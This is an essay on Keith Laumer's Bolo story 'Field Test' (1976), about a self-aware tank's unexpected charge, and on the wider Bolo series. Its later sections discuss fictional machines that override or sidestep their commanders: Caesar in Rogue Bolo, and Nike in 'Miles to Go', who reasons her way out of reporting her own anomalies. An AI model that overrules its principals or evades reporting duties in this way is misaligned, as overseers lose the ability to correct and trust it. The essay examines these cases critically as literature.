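# Keith Laumer's "Field Test" (1976) and its self-aware war machine

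## The story and how it is told

"Field Test" is a short story by the American science fiction writer Keith Laumer about the first battle of a giant tank that thinks for itself. Its commanders are desperate and send it out untested. They expect it to fall back under nuclear bombardment, but it charges. The magazine *Analog* published the story in March 1976. It belongs to a series about such tanks, called Bolos, which Laumer began in 1960 and other writers continued after his death.

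### Laumer and the Bolos

Laumer (1925–1993) was in the army from 1943 to 1945, took an architecture degree at the University of Illinois, and spent 1953 to 1956 in the US Air Force, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Laumer, Keith*. He then joined the Foreign Service, and in 1960 he returned to the Air Force as a captain. His first published story, "Greylorn", had come out in 1959, and he wrote a great deal for more than a decade. His two best-known series drew on his diplomatic and military careers. The Retief stories are mostly comedies about an interstellar diplomat who has to work around his bumbling superiors. The Bolo stories are about soldiers, most of them machines.

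A Bolo is an enormous fictional tank. Laumer gave the Bolos many successive models, which he numbered as Marks. The early ones are General Motors products from Detroit, according to Alan Brown's *Who Guards the Guards?* (2016), and at first they seem like better versions of ordinary tanks, with more and more of the work automated. Later models are larger and much stranger. TV Tropes, a wiki that catalogues storytelling conventions, lists the Mark XXXIII at 32,000 tons, a figure from some of the later novels.

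Laumer also wrote a mock history of the machines, and *Rogue Bolo (#2)*, a literary agency's page for one of the later books, quotes the part that leads up to "Field Test". The Mark XV is the first Bolo that normally operates with nobody on board. Military leaders worry that an enemy might capture and use one, and this worry leads to the Mark XX, which is "self-directing (and, quite incidentally, self-aware)". A self-directing machine chooses and carries out its actions in battle without a human operator. A self-aware machine has a point of view and a sense of itself, which self-direction does not require, and Laumer's "quite incidentally" suggests that the designers did not set out to create it. The High Command dislikes the result and, in the words of the mock history, "professed to believe" that a Bolo with no operator might run amok. The word "professed" leaves open the possibility that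 the generals had other reasons.

The machine in "Field Test" is a Mark XX with the unit letters DNE. According to TV Tropes, its commander and support crew call it Denny, a name made from those letters.

### Publication

Ben Bova was the editor of *Analog* when the story appeared, and Vincent Di Fate's cover for the issue illustrated it. Readers rated the fiction in each issue in a regular poll, where a lower score was better. Author Wars' bibliographic listing, *Analog Science Fiction/Science Fact, March 1976*, records that "Field Test" came third of four with 2.410, behind an instalment of Frank Herbert's *Children of Dune* (1.694) and "A Penny's Worth" (2.205), and ahead of "Blessing in Disguise" (3.513).

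The story first appeared in a book within months, when Berkley/Putnam published the hardcover collection *Bolo: The Annals of the Dinochrome Brigade*, named for the fictional unit to which the Bolos belong. Author Wars' *Bolo* dates the collection to August 1976, citing the trade magazine *Locus*. Paperback editions of the collection followed in 1984 and 1986. According to Author Wars' *Field Test*, Reginald Bretnor reprinted the story in *Orion's Sword* in 1980, and Joe Haldeman, Martin H. Greenberg and Charles G. Waugh reprinted it in *Supertanks* in 1987. In June 1990 Baen Books combined the 1976 collection with the later *Rogue Bolo* as Laumer's *The Compleat Bolo*, the edition Brown reviews. The stories in it run roughly in order of Mark number, and "Field Test" is the first to feature an autonomous Bolo.

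### The plot

Two powers are at war in "Field Test". Brown describes them as a western Concordiat and an eastern People's Republic in a Cold War setting. G. W. Thomas gives the fullest summary of what happens next in *Bolos*, an essay that covers Laumer's original Bolo stories in the order he wrote them. According to Thomas, the People's Republic attacks and Cold City has to evacuate. The Concordiat has a new, untested Bolo, the first to receive what Thomas calls AI chips.

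Brown reports that the commanders have mixed feelings about deploying the machine but finally do so out of desperation. Bick, in *Reading Around in Old SF Magazines*, a forum thread of reviews, could not see why using the Mark XX should be such a dilemma when the army presumably still had earlier models that would have done the job. Laumer's mock history explains why generals would be reluctant to let a Mark XX loose, since they fear, or say they fear, a Bolo that no operator guides. It does not explain where all the older Bolos have gone, and neither do Brown and Thomas. Bick seems to have found a real gap, or at least a point that Laumer passed over quickly.

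So Denny goes out untested to meet the advancing enemy, which bombards it with nuclear weapons. According to Thomas, the military observers on Denny's own side are sure it will retreat to save itself. Their prediction has some logic, because a machine that is self-aware and can direct itself has something to lose and is able to act on that.

Thomas writes that Denny advances, breaks the enemy line and throws the attackers back. TV Tropes also describes an enemy defeat, but says that Denny makes a "suicide charge" out of the inferno and that the sight of it causes the enemy to break and run. Denny therefore wins by force in Thomas's account and largely by fright in the other, though the two may well go together. The word "suicide" calls for more caution because it implies that Denny expected to be destroyed, whereas Thomas says only that it went forward and later died. Brown does not describe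 the fighting. He says that things go better than the commanders expect, and only because the Bolo does something they "completely did not foresee".

According to Thomas, the project manager then asks Denny why it did not pull back. The wiki adds that the questioners were hoping to hear of some superhuman strategy that the human commanders had missed. Denny instead answers, "For the honor of the regiment," which is the last line of the story.

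In Thomas's account, radiation kills Denny soon after the questioning. Brown mentions no death. Thomas also takes Denny to be the Bolo of "The Last Command", a story Laumer had published nine years earlier. In that story, a construction project wakes a damaged and highly radioactive machine that has lain underground for years. If Thomas is right, Denny shuts down for years rather than dying. None of the other reviewers makes this connection, so it is safer to treat Denny's story as ending where "Field Test" ends.

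### What Denny was ordered to do

The reviewers describe Denny acting in a way nobody expected, but they don't say that it disobeyed an order. Thomas says that the observers knew it would retreat. In Brown's account, the commanders fail to foresee the charge, and on TV Tropes, the questioners are puzzled by it. None of the three mentions an instruction to retreat, attack or hold.

The charge could be an act of obedience, independent judgment or disobedience, depending on the missing order. If the commanders told Denny to stop the enemy whatever the losses, it did as they asked, and they are surprised at how literally a machine could take them. If they sent it forward and left the rest to its judgment, which is the purpose of building a self-directing tank, it broke no order and simply judged differently from the way they would have. It disobeyed only if it received a command to withdraw and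 ignored it.

The project manager asks the machine, "Why did you not pull back?" An officer would ask this of a subordinate who had defied him, but so would an engineer whose prediction had just failed. The question is therefore little help in deciding whether the machine disobeyed an order or did something its builders had not predicted.

A little indirect evidence suggests that Denny did not disobey orders. Brown's whole review is about the problem of controlling armed guardians, so he had good reason to notice a mutiny. He mentions the "insubordination" of the machine in *Rogue Bolo* but says nothing similar about Denny. TV Tropes lists the charge under "Honor Before Reason", not in its entry on Bolos that seem to have gone rogue. But these are short summaries that could easily have left out an order, so it remains unsettled what Denny was told to do and whether it disobeyed.

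### Letters, memos and the machine's own voice

According to Thomas, Laumer tells the story through memos, letters and conversations, jumping from one character to the next. Bick notes that the many points of view include that of Denny, the self-aware Mark XX. Readers therefore follow the invasion through people who each know part of it, and also learn what Denny is thinking while the others all try to predict him.

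This arrangement suits the plot, which depends on a mistake about a machine's inner workings. The humans see Denny from outside and reason from theory. Laumer had already found out how much a Bolo's own voice could add in "Combat Unit" (1960), where the machine narrates. It thrashes its treads as if in pain while feeding on the current its captors are pouring into it, and the narration lets the reader in on the trick that the captors miss. In "Field Test", the humans watch Denny's charge succeed but still have to ask at the end why Denny made it.

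Thomas offers two explanations for the form and does not choose between them. The first is that Laumer may have been responding to the New Wave, a 1960s movement that brought experimental writing into science fiction and treated the old adventure story as passé. Thomas compares Laumer's technique to that of John Brunner's novel *The Sheep Look Up* (1972), and traces it back from there to John Dos Passos, the American novelist who cut newspaper headlines and scraps of biography into his fiction in the 1930s. The second is that Laumer had suffered a stroke, and a story in short separate pieces may have been what he was able to write.

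Thomas dates Laumer's stroke to 1971, whereas SF Encyclopedia says that he published more sparingly after 1973, "affected by illness". Both can be right, because publishers often take a year or more to bring out a finished manuscript, and a stroke in 1971 could well have reduced his new titles only about two years later. The Encyclopedia's checklist lists three of his novels published as books in 1972, one in 1973, and then no new novel until 1978. On either date, the illness came before "Field Test".

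Laumer's stroke came before "Field Test" but did not necessarily cause its documentary form. The best support for the medical explanation is *Rogue Bolo* (1986), which is also a string of letters, notes and transcripts. Brown, who mentions the illness when discussing that book, says it sometimes reads more like a detailed outline than a finished work, but he makes no such complaint about "Field Test". Parts of the method are also older than the stroke. "The Last Command" already switches between a Bolo speaking in the first person and humans in the third, so only the use of documents was new in 1976. Laumer could also still move a reader by other means after the stroke. Thomas himself thinks that "Final Mission", from 1986, shows him "in all his glory".

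The New Wave explanation also has a problem. Bick, who read the story alongside a year's worth of other fiction from *Analog*, thought its prose a little old-fashioned for 1976 and its message about the futility of war blunt, perhaps hackneyed. If Laumer was trying to keep up with the experimental writers, he borrowed their layout but kept his own style. Perhaps the simplest explanation is that the officials' correspondence suits a story about officials misjudging a machine, even if Laumer's health or other motives also influenced the form.

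Readers disagree about whether the storytelling works. Thomas grants that the jumping about shows many sides of the invasion, but he finds less emotional force in it than in the earlier stories. Bick found that the story moved quickly and held his interest, but called it so-so. Brown liked it more. He thinks Laumer makes a frightening monster human enough for the reader to care about it. A commenter on his review, signing as Eugene R., named "Field Test" alongside "The Last Command" as the best of the Bolo stories and said he could still feel its emotional pull after repeated readings.

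## Autonomy, obedience and honour in the machine

People who call Denny autonomous or disobedient may mean several things, so it helps to separate automation, self-direction, self-awareness and disobedience before asking why Denny charged.

An automated machine carries out a task that somebody set for it in advance, so an automated sentry can keep people out for decades without reconsidering whom it is keeping out. The two tanks in Laumer's *The Night of the Trolls* (1963) are like this. One guards an underground base and the other a spaceship full of sleeping travellers, and both are still on guard some eighty years later, after civilisation has collapsed. The magazine introduced the story with a line about a machine that defends its post but "had forgotten it had friends".

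Denny is automated too, but it also directs itself. During a nuclear bombardment, it has to decide whether to hold its position, retreat or advance. It is self-aware as well, since Laumer tells part of the story from inside its mind.

Disobeying means acting against an order, so nobody could detect it by inspecting the machine. Whether Denny disobeyed remains unresolved because the reviews leave out its orders.

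### How the Bolos became autonomous

Laumer wrote a mock history of the Bolos, "A Short History of the Bolo Fighting Machines", for the 1976 collection. Thomas says it starts from real tanks and extrapolates from there. It appeared again in *Rogue Bolo*, according to Author Wars' *A Short History of the Bolo Fighting Machines*. The publisher SF Gateway prints an extract headed "An Abbreviated History of the Bolo", which is probably the same text.

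The extract covers the step from full automation to self-direction. The Mark XV Model M, the first completely automated Bolo, stayed in service on remote worlds for more than two centuries. Engineers kept improving its circuits and weapons, yet it remained "basically unchanged". Then came the Mark XX Model B, which Laumer calls the "next and final major advance in Bolo technology". He therefore treats self-direction as a separate advance rather than the automatic result of better circuits.

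David Weber, one of the writers who continued the series, filled in the other steps in *A Brief Technical History of the Bolo* (1995), which takes the form of a scholarly monograph from the year 4029. The main changes in the division of labour are these:

| Mark | What the machine does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| I | Helps to aim the guns | Four people drive and fight it |
| II | Organises information for one operator | One person runs the whole tank |
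| X, later models | Follows a battle plan loaded beforehand | A crewman steps in when the plan does not fit |
| XV | Fights with nobody on board | A distant controller handles surprises |
| XV, Models Q and R | Changes its battle plan on the move | Somebody authorises this before the battle |
| XX | Directs itself in combat | Commanders must order almost everything else |
| XXIV | Plans strategy as well as tactics | Designers still restrict its powers outside combat |

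Weber says that the last Mark XVs "gave a very good impersonation" of a self-directed machine. An observer might see no difference between a tank that revises its plan within limits and one that decides for itself. The difference would show only when something happened that the plan did not allow for.

Weber's scheme is no guide to what Laumer had in mind in 1976. It dates the Mark XX to 2796 and gives it alien opponents, which fits badly with the war between east and west in "Field Test". The restrictions it places on the Mark XX also resemble the safeguards in the later stories.

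### Why build a machine that can refuse?

The SF Gateway extract does not explain how self-direction would ease the fear of capture that led to the Mark XX, but Laumer's other stories suggest that a tank that acts on any command it receives will work for anyone who can send one. In "Courier" (1961), as Thomas recounts, the diplomat Retief and a companion disable an old Bolo by hacking its controls.

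In Laumer's "Combat Unit", alien captors have cut out a Mark XXXI's memory and most of its basic circuits, hoping to make "a docile slave" of it. At first the machine obeys, entering a sealed chamber when told to. Then it traces the order through its own circuits, finds that the order came from a part the enemy had tampered with, and concludes that it was "not a legal command". It ignores the next order. Self-direction therefore protects a Bolo from capture, because the machine can judge who is entitled to command it.

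The generals had reason to be uneasy about the same ability, since a tank that can refuse an enemy's order has most of what it needs to refuse theirs. Laumer treats this with some humour. In his history, the generals worry about capture until somebody offers them a solution, and the High Command "now" professes to fear that solution, a Bolo without an operator.

If Denny's self-awareness was only incidental, nobody had specified what the machine would care about once it was self-aware. The people watching its first battle had to guess what it cared about.

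### The failed forecast

The observers' forecast can be set out as an argument:

1. The machine values its own survival.
2. Only retreat will save it.
3. It can work this out.
4. Therefore it will retreat.

The conclusion does not follow even if all three premises are true. Plenty of soldiers value their lives, see that only retreating will save them, and stay where they are. To predict a retreat, the observers must also assume that the machine values survival above anything it would lose by retreating.

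That hidden assumption is the one that fails. The claim that only retreat would save Denny seems roughly right, since Denny advanced and did not survive, though after so much bombardment a retreat might also have come too late. Denny could probably work this out too. According to a reader's review on ThriftBooks' page for *Honor of the Regiment*, a later collection named after Denny's answer, the commander asks why it continued its charge "when he knew he would be destroyed". The reviewer may have added the detail that Denny knew, because in Thomas's version the commander asks only why Denny did not pull back. But a computer built for combat would probably have noticed the danger.

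The modest form of the first premise is true, at least if Denny resembles the narrator of "Combat Unit". That machine looks into its "personality center", the store of basic data that holds its identity together, and finds the words "I fear oblivion", followed by a wish to go on performing its function. It wants to survive because it has work to do, so it will risk its survival when the work requires it. In one recorded battle it advances through radiation that could reach even the protected core of its mind. It is afraid, but it thinks of four disabled comrades waiting for rescue and concludes, "We cannot withdraw." It ends up parked over the mouth of an enemy missile tube, blocking an armed missile with its own hull.

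This Bolo is a much later model than Denny and appears in a story Laumer wrote sixteen years earlier, so it can't prove what Denny felt. The story does show that Laumer had long imagined Bolos that feared destruction and went forward anyway.

After the victory, the observers had to explain why their forecast had been wrong. They hoped to hear about some superhuman strategy, which would leave most of that forecast intact. They were ready to accept that Denny was cleverer than they were. It would still be a machine that calculated the most advantageous course, and the humans would simply have calculated badly.

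"For the honor of the regiment" is the sort of thing an old soldier might say, a very ordinary answer for such an extraordinary machine. It does not explain why the charge worked, and a general could not use it to plan the next one. The questioners, who had built the machine, were asking about its intelligence and learned about its loyalties. According to TV Tropes, they were awestruck.

### Where the honour came from

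Brown attributes motives like Denny's to the designers, who program their machines to respect honour, camaraderie, bravery and dedication. Laumer may well have thought of it this way, but the explanation raises a difficulty in "Field Test". If the engineers had deliberately made Denny rank honour above survival, somebody on the project ought to have predicted the charge, and the project manager would hardly have needed to ask about it. Perhaps they programmed in the military virtues without expecting Denny to take them so seriously.

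Denny might instead have learned honour from records of earlier soldiers. The ThriftBooks reviewer, who served twenty years in the navy, reads the charge this way, as self-sacrifice that upholds a unit's history and traditions. But military history also includes many sensible withdrawals that a machine could have taken as precedents for falling back, so the records alone can't explain why Denny admired the people who stayed.

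Denny could not have acquired its honour through long service, since this was its first battle. The machine in "Combat Unit" has had that chance. It remembers a ceremony at which the brigade's anthem played, with the line "we are the Dinochrome, ancient and worthy", and it has welded decorations to its turret. Denny, the first of its kind, has no such memories and no fellow Mark XXs, so the regimental honour it defends must rest mostly on other people's deeds.

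Despite this, the honour may still be Denny's own. Human soldiers also get their regimental pride from others, through drill, flags and stories about the dead, and few people would say that the pride is therefore not theirs. In "Combat Unit", loyalty, obedience and comradeship are in the same basic store as the machine's first impressions of light and sound. If they were removed, it is not clear that anyone would be left to have motives. TV Tropes similarly remarks of Bolos in general that the line between what they are programmed to do and what they want to do "gets murky at times".

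A reviewer for the science fiction news site File 770 (2015), a fan of the original stories, complains that the classic stories never address why intelligent tanks accept human command or sacrifice themselves. He credits Tom Kratman's novella "Big Boys Don't Cry", about a sentient fighting machine called Maggie, with raising such questions. The complaint is partly fair to "Field Test", in which the project manager does ask Denny about its sacrifice. But the story ends on the answer, so nobody asks why a new machine should care about a regiment.

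### Is an honourable machine a safer one?

Honour is a good defence against an enemy who wants to subvert the machine. A tank that valued survival above everything would be open to threats, and perhaps to bribes. An enemy could promise to spare it if it stood aside. Denny's motive removes this danger, as the Mark XX was meant to do.

It is a weaker defence against bad judgment. The narrator of "Combat Unit" asks permission to leave its assigned mission and attack an enemy battery, and its commander agrees. Soon afterwards it fires its main weapons without asking, on the grounds that "The Commander will understand that I do not have time to request permission." The commander probably would understand, but the machine is acting on a guess. It does so for the sake of its comrades, and a less devoted machine might have waited for an answer.

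Honour did not make Denny especially hard to predict. An old-fashioned infantry officer might easily have forecast the charge, and anyone who had heard Denny's answer would do better next time. The observers went wrong because they misunderstood what it wanted. But understanding its motive would only have shown that flight was unlikely, since Denny could also have honoured the regiment by standing its ground or by fighting a slow rearguard action while Cold City evacuated.

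If the charge had failed, Denny's motive and courage would have been the same, but the questioners would probably have looked for a fault in its circuits instead of a stroke of genius. They might also have lost the only Mark XX and exposed the people still leaving the city. Brown calls the story "a triumph of military virtues over common sense", but the triumph depends on the enemy line giving way. The ThriftBooks reviewer says there had seemed to be no chance of stopping the enemy, even with Denny's extra firepower. If Denny knew that too, it was either taking a desperate gamble or not thinking about the odds at all. One successful charge does not show that honour is a good way to choose between charging and retreating.

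Suppose that the charge is going well and the commander orders Denny to stop. This is a harder test, because honour can support either choice: a good soldier is expected both to obey and to stay in the fight. Human armies have never been consistent about which duty comes first. At Copenhagen in 1801, Nelson ignored his superior's signal to break off the action, and he was made a viscount after winning the battle.

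"Combat Unit" suggests that a Bolo would want to know whether the order was genuine and, if it was, would give it great weight, since obedience is among its most basic data. Neither that story nor, judging by the reviews, "Field Test" shows what a Bolo would do when obedience and comradeship conflict and there is no time to talk. A commander could reasonably admire Denny's answer and still want to know how a Bolo would resolve that conflict before building another.

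### Asimov's laws and Laumer's virtues

Brown compares the Bolos with Isaac Asimov's robots, which must follow the Three Laws of Robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the first, and the third requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the others. Brown points out that rules centred on not harming humans would be "wildly inappropriate" for a weapon. Denny's enemies in "Field Test" are human, so the first law would have prevented it from firing on them.

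The two schemes do agree that other things come before self-preservation. Asimov puts it last, and Denny puts it below honour. The observers expected survival to win, contrary to both schemes.

Asimov's laws and Laumer's virtues differ most in how they handle conflicting demands. Asimov ranks his laws, so a robot ordered to stop should stop unless someone would be harmed as a result. Laumer does not rank his virtues, so they do not settle what a brave and dedicated machine should do when its commander calls it back.

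If a weapons designer deleted the first law and kept the rest, the tank would obey humans and otherwise look after itself. But the second law does not distinguish between one human's orders and another's, so the tank would serve whoever captured it, and Laumer's generals would again have the problem they had before the Mark XX. Loyalty solves that problem because it is directed at particular people, but the machine then has to decide what it owes them.

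Brown is fond of Denny, but he is also a retired reserve officer, and he thinks it unlikely that anyone will ever develop a real machine "as loyal and wise as a Bolo". He believes that armies are moving towards the attempt, and he does not look forward to it. His fondness is compatible with his doubt, because Laumer could make Denny loyal simply by writing it that way, which an engineer cannot do. Wisdom matters too, since a machine as devoted as Denny but with poor judgment would endanger everyone near it.

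### Would Denny pass a real test?

Some real weapons direct themselves within narrow limits but have no self-awareness. The US Navy's Phalanx gun became operational in 1977, a year after "Field Test" appeared. According to the magazine Lightspeed, it searches for incoming missiles and aircraft, selects its targets, fires, and stops firing automatically, because the threats arrive too fast for people to react.

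The US Defense Department sets its policy on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing to show that a weapon works as anticipated against an enemy who adapts.

Denny might barely meet the directive's requirement for human judgment, because the directive does not require a person to approve every shot, and commanders did decide to send it into battle, though without understanding what they were sending. It would fail the testing requirement because the battle was the test. Winning would not change that, since Denny did the opposite of what the observers expected. The directive lets the deputy secretary of defense waive the special senior review of a new autonomous weapon, except for the legal part,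 in cases of urgent military need, and Denny's commanders would presumably have applied for that waiver.

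## Its place among the Bolo stories

Laumer started the Bolos' history near its end. "Combat Unit" (1960), his first story about them, takes place after centuries of war have pushed humans and their enemies back to roughly the technology of the years before atomic power. He did not write the first battle of the first self-aware Bolo until 1976. *The Compleat Bolo* puts the stories in rough order of Mark number instead, so a reader of the book meets them in a very different order from the one in which Laumer wrote them:

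| Order in the book | First published | The Bolo when the story begins |
|---|---|---|
| "The Night of the Trolls" | 1963 | On guard at a ruined base |
| "Courier" | 1961 | About two hundred years old |
| "Field Test" | 1976 | New |
| "The Last Command" | 1967 | Damaged and underground |
| "A Relic of War" | 1969 | Retired, on a town green |
| "Combat Unit" | 1960 | Stripped of its guns, in enemy hands |
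| *Rogue Bolo* | 1986 | New |
| "Final Mission" | 1986 | In a local museum |

Thomas observes in *Bolos* that Laumer set nearly all of these stories after the tanks had become relics. He suggests that Laumer, who was a young man during the Second World War, may have felt by 1960 that nuclear missiles had ended the tank's best days. "Field Test" is less nostalgic, since Denny is brand new and drives straight through a nuclear bombardment. But *Analog* had already published "The Last Command" and "A Relic of War", so its regular readers knew what could become of an old Bolo before they read about the first one that could think.

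### Loyal machines after their wars

In Laumer's "The Night of the Trolls", a man named Jackson wakes from suspended animation at an abandoned base, and an unmanned Bolo sounds its siren at him. He drops flat, sets his suit to hold in his body heat, and lets the wind carry off a burning scrap of paper, which the Bolo shoots. The Bolo then tries to fire its heavy guns at an approaching convoy, but they have no ammunition left, and it goes back on patrol.

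The scene is comic, but it also shows that a machine that only follows a program has little loyalty. Jackson worked for three years on the spaceship project that the tanks protect, yet the Bolo hunts him because he isn't carrying the right electronic pass. A local warlord wants Jackson to help him control the tanks, and nothing in their programming would make them prefer a better master. Jackson eventually beats the warlord by luring him and his Bolo into an empty missile silo.

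"The Last Command" is about a Bolo whose ability to think makes it more dangerous. Construction of a new spaceport wakes the machine, which is damaged and disoriented but still has its final order to attack. It mistakes a nearby city for an enemy fortress and heads toward it, and the engineers can't stop it.

Laumer had already written a version of this situation, "Combat Unit", in which the machine was right. Its narrator, also damaged and short of information, works out that it is a prisoner. It then blows up the building around it, revives its comrades and assumes command in its commander's absence, which it calls "an unprecedented step". It leads the others against the nearest enemy population centre, 23.45 kilometres away, and meets no resistance.

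The reader cheers because the creatures in that settlement really are the enemy. In "The Last Command", a Bolo with equally poor information concludes that it has found an enemy stronghold, but the place is full of the people it was built to protect. The second machine may be just as intelligent and loyal as the first, but it is unlucky in where it wakes up.

The resemblance to Denny is even more uncomfortable. Denny keeps advancing under fire for the honour of the regiment, and the buried Bolo, badly damaged, keeps advancing to carry out an order. Anyone who admires Denny but not the buried Bolo needs a reason other than disobedience or a lack of devotion. The buried Bolo is dangerous because it is obeying an order that nobody has cancelled. The two stories are side by side in *The Compleat Bolo*, so the reader goes directly from Denny's victory to the march on the city.

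James Sanders, a former lieutenant who is now old and unhappy, faces the buried Bolo. He knows its radiation will kill him, but he goes out to it anyway and gets to ride in a Bolo one last time. Brown thinks this is perhaps the best of all the Bolo stories. He first read it as a teenager and found it more moving once he was a retired officer himself. In his view, it shows both the danger of giving a machine power over life and death and that courage can prevail.

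But it is Sanders's courage that saves the city. The Bolo is brave too, and its bravery is much of the problem. A city also can't count on having a pensioner like Sanders nearby. If he had died a year earlier, the engineers would have needed another solution.

Laumer partly blames the army. According to Thomas, it abandoned its Bolos because repairs cost too much, and he compares this to the way society loses interest in its veterans. Sanders and the machine have both stayed loyal to an army that had no further use for them. Burying the machine may have been cheaper than repairing it, but doing so left a working weapon underground with its last order still in force.

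Thomas identifies this machine as Denny, which is very unlikely. Both Bolos are radioactive and refuse to give up, which may explain the confusion, but Denny is the first of its kind, and in Thomas's own account it dies at the end of "Field Test". Sanders belongs to a later time, when there are enough Bolos for the army to balk at the repair bill. Thomas is not always reliable on details, either. He calls the narrator of "Combat Unit" a Mark XXXIII, but in Laumer's text it is a Mark XXXI.

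In "A Relic of War", Laumer considered what to do about old Bolos before they go wrong. A Bolo called Bobby stands on a town green on a distant planet, like the old guns outside American veterans' halls. It has little of its intelligence left, and the townspeople enjoy talking to it. When a government agent named Crewe arrives to disable it, they claim it as salvage and tell him to leave it alone. Crewe's presence wakes an ancient enemy buried in the same battlefield, and Bobby fights it and saves the town. Crewe shuts Bobby down anyway, and the machine accepts its death like a soldier.

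Thomas remarks that death is Bobby's only reward. Brown says that by the end everyone's viewpoint has changed, including the reader's. The rescue seems to prove both sides right. Bobby was as loyal as the townspeople believed, but it was also still a weapon, as Crewe feared. If it had woken with the buried Bolo's delusion, it could have done to the town what it did to the enemy.

### A Bolo that overrules its masters

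*Rogue Bolo* goes much further than "Field Test". Its machine is a huge new Bolo, nicknamed Caesar after its unit letters, CSR, on a future Earth ruled by an Empire. Caesar detects an alien threat and sets out to defeat it without waiting for its commanders. Laumer doesn't seem to explain why it could not have warned them instead. According to Brown, the machine soon loses faith in the people it serves, "and the tail begins to wag the dog".

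Denny surprised the people in charge, whereas Caesar takes over from them. Caesar is still loyal, but Brown describes it as loyal to its creators' "better interests", which a machine can serve while ignoring all their orders. Laumer makes this acceptable by writing the book as a farce with foolish humans and an almost omnipotent Bolo. With cleverer humans or a less reliable machine, the story would be frightening. Someone like Sanders might be able to call off a Bolo that wants to obey, but Caesar has already decided that it knows better than its commanders.

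Thomas also says that Laumer expanded "Field Test" into *Rogue Bolo*, but the plots don't support this. The later book uses the same documentary form but tells a different story. Its machine, Caesar, fights aliens for an Empire, while Denny, the machine in "Field Test", fights humans for one side in a cold war.

"Final Mission", from the same 1986 volume, has a much kinder ending than "A Relic of War". Two boys accidentally wake a Bolo in a ramshackle war museum just as spider-like aliens called the Deng invade. One of the boys, Dub, becomes its commander. The town derelict turns out to be General Henry, who fell from power because he refused an order to burn out the reactors of the Bolo regiments after a war. Here a human officer disobeys for the machines' sake, and Laumer treats him as a hero. The Bolo, called JNA or Johnny, saves everyone, receives honours, and goes back to translating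 *Gilgamesh* while it waits for its next battle.

### Other writers

In the year Laumer died, Baen (1993) used Denny's answer as the title of an anthology of new Bolo stories, *Honor of the Regiment*. David Drake, Mercedes Lackey and Larry Dixon were among the contributors. By 2016, Brown counted six such anthologies and seven novels. The line became a motto and lost its surprise. In "Field Test", nobody in the room expects the answer, but a reader who has seen it on a paperback cover will expect any Bolo to think that way.

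The later books often treat Bolo and commander more as equals. Publishers Weekly's review of William H. Keith's *Bolo Strike* describes the tanks as "partners rather than mere tools", although the reviewer thought the book had about as much depth as a computer war game. The magazine's review of John Ringo and Linda Evans's *The Road to Damascus* recommends it to readers interested in ethics as well as tactics. The novel's Bolo, a surplus machine on loan to a colony, eventually refuses dishonourable orders.

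David Weber's collection *Bolo!* (2005) contains several variations on Laumer's problems. According to the jacket copy, one Bolo must decide whether to obey an order that amounts to genocide, and another, with a damaged mind, believes it is protecting two children from an enemy that does not exist. The second Bolo's delusion is close to the one in "The Last Command". The collection also reprints Weber's short novel "Miles to Go" (1995), which describes in detail how a nervous army might try to make Bolos safe.

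### The safeguards in "Miles to Go"

Captain Paul Merrit, in disgrace for striking a superior officer, arrives on the farming planet Santa Cruz to take command of Nike, a Mark XXIII Bolo that headquarters lost track of about eighty years before. Weber treats "Field Test" as part of Nike's history. Her memory includes records of the opposition that Denny's supporters had to overcome two centuries earlier before the army let Denny fight the People's Republic.

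In one of the early chapters, which Baen has published online, Weber explains how designers limited the first self-aware Bolos. They divided each machine's mind into separate systems that could combine fully only in battle. At other times a Bolo had "the initiative of a rock" and depended on humans for direction. The early machines' bloodthirsty personalities partly justified this, but the designers were also responding to an old human fear of creations that turn on their makers.

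The safeguard made it more likely that a Bolo would accidentally wake up ready to fight. Fighting was the only thing these Bolos knew how to do on their own, and a failing part or a corrupted file could switch on their autonomy. They were also bad at telling an unauthorised visitor from a hostile one. The Dinochrome Brigade therefore spent decades hunting down abandoned Bolos and burning out their command centres, much as Crewe does in "A Relic of War". Merrit thinks the work always felt like murder, though he doesn't doubt that it was necessary.

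Nike is different because her first commander, Major Marina Stavrakas, gave her a mind that is fully awake outside battle. When Merrit flies in, she notices that his craft is transmitting the code of a man who would now be 124 years old. An ordinary Mark XXIII on standby might well have killed him. Nike reasons that the craft can't do her much harm, looks at the pilot and, after thinking for about five seconds, decides to let him in. She keeps a rifle trained on his head while she checks his records, and fully accepts him only when he gives the password.

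In this episode, greater awareness makes the machine safer, because Nike can think about a stranger before deciding to shoot. Greater awareness might not have helped the Bolo in "The Last Command", which could also think but was damaged and had no trustworthy information. Nike has working sensors and an undamaged mind.

In the next chapter from Baen, Nike tells Merrit that she was meant to undergo an "extended field test" on Santa Cruz, but a war broke out and the army put her on active duty instead. Weber surely meant this to echo Denny. Merrit is delighted to have found an experimental machine and decides not to tell headquarters, which might take Nike away or dismantle her. Nike later worries about this because she is supposed to report anomalies in her own systems, but she decides that the rules don't strictly require it, since her commander already knows. She recognises that she has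 become what Merrit calls a "rules lawyer". Nobody has disobeyed an order yet, but the safeguards are already weaker than headquarters thinks.

Weber's other main safeguard is much harsher. The Total Systems Override Program, or Omega Worm, erases a Bolo's mind if it refuses an authorised order, and a human operator can also trigger it directly. If Denny had carried such a program, ignoring a valid order to withdraw would have triggered it, but the charge alone would not have, because it defied the observers' predictions rather than an order.

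The Omega Worm, a program meant to protect humans from a treacherous machine, kills Nike after she refuses to obey an officer who is a traitor. The program works as its designers intended, but it responds to the authority behind an order, and a traitor can hold that authority. The narrator of "Combat Unit" could reject a false command because it came from the enemy, but Nike's bad order comes through her own chain of command, so the program protects the traitor from her.

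Weber describes the aftermath in *A Brief Technical History of the Bolo*. Resistance to giving Bolos more freedom lasted until 3025, when their headquarters reviewed Nike's battle record and the army was persuaded to trust later machines with much more. A model introduced four years later had almost none of the old inhibitions. The army kept the Omega Worm, with revised conditions for triggering it, so that it could still kill a Bolo that went rogue through damage or neglect.

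### Reviews and awards

Rob Chilson reviewed the 1976 collection in *Delap's F & SF Review* in January 1977, and Spider Robinson reviewed it in *Galaxy* that May. That summer, C. Ben Ostrander recommended it in *The Space Gamer*, a magazine about science fiction games, because a Bolo is "somewhat similar to the Ogre". The Ogre is the giant robot tank in a board game of the same name, in which one player usually commands it against a force of smaller units. Metagaming published both the game and the magazine, so Ostrander's readers would have followed the comparison easily.

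The comparison between Bolos and Ogres has also lasted. Two people commenting on Brown's review mention the game, and one says he always pictured Bolos as Ogres. The two machines are alike mostly in size and firepower. A player makes the Ogre's decisions and knows why it is charging, but Denny's makers had to ask Denny why it charged.

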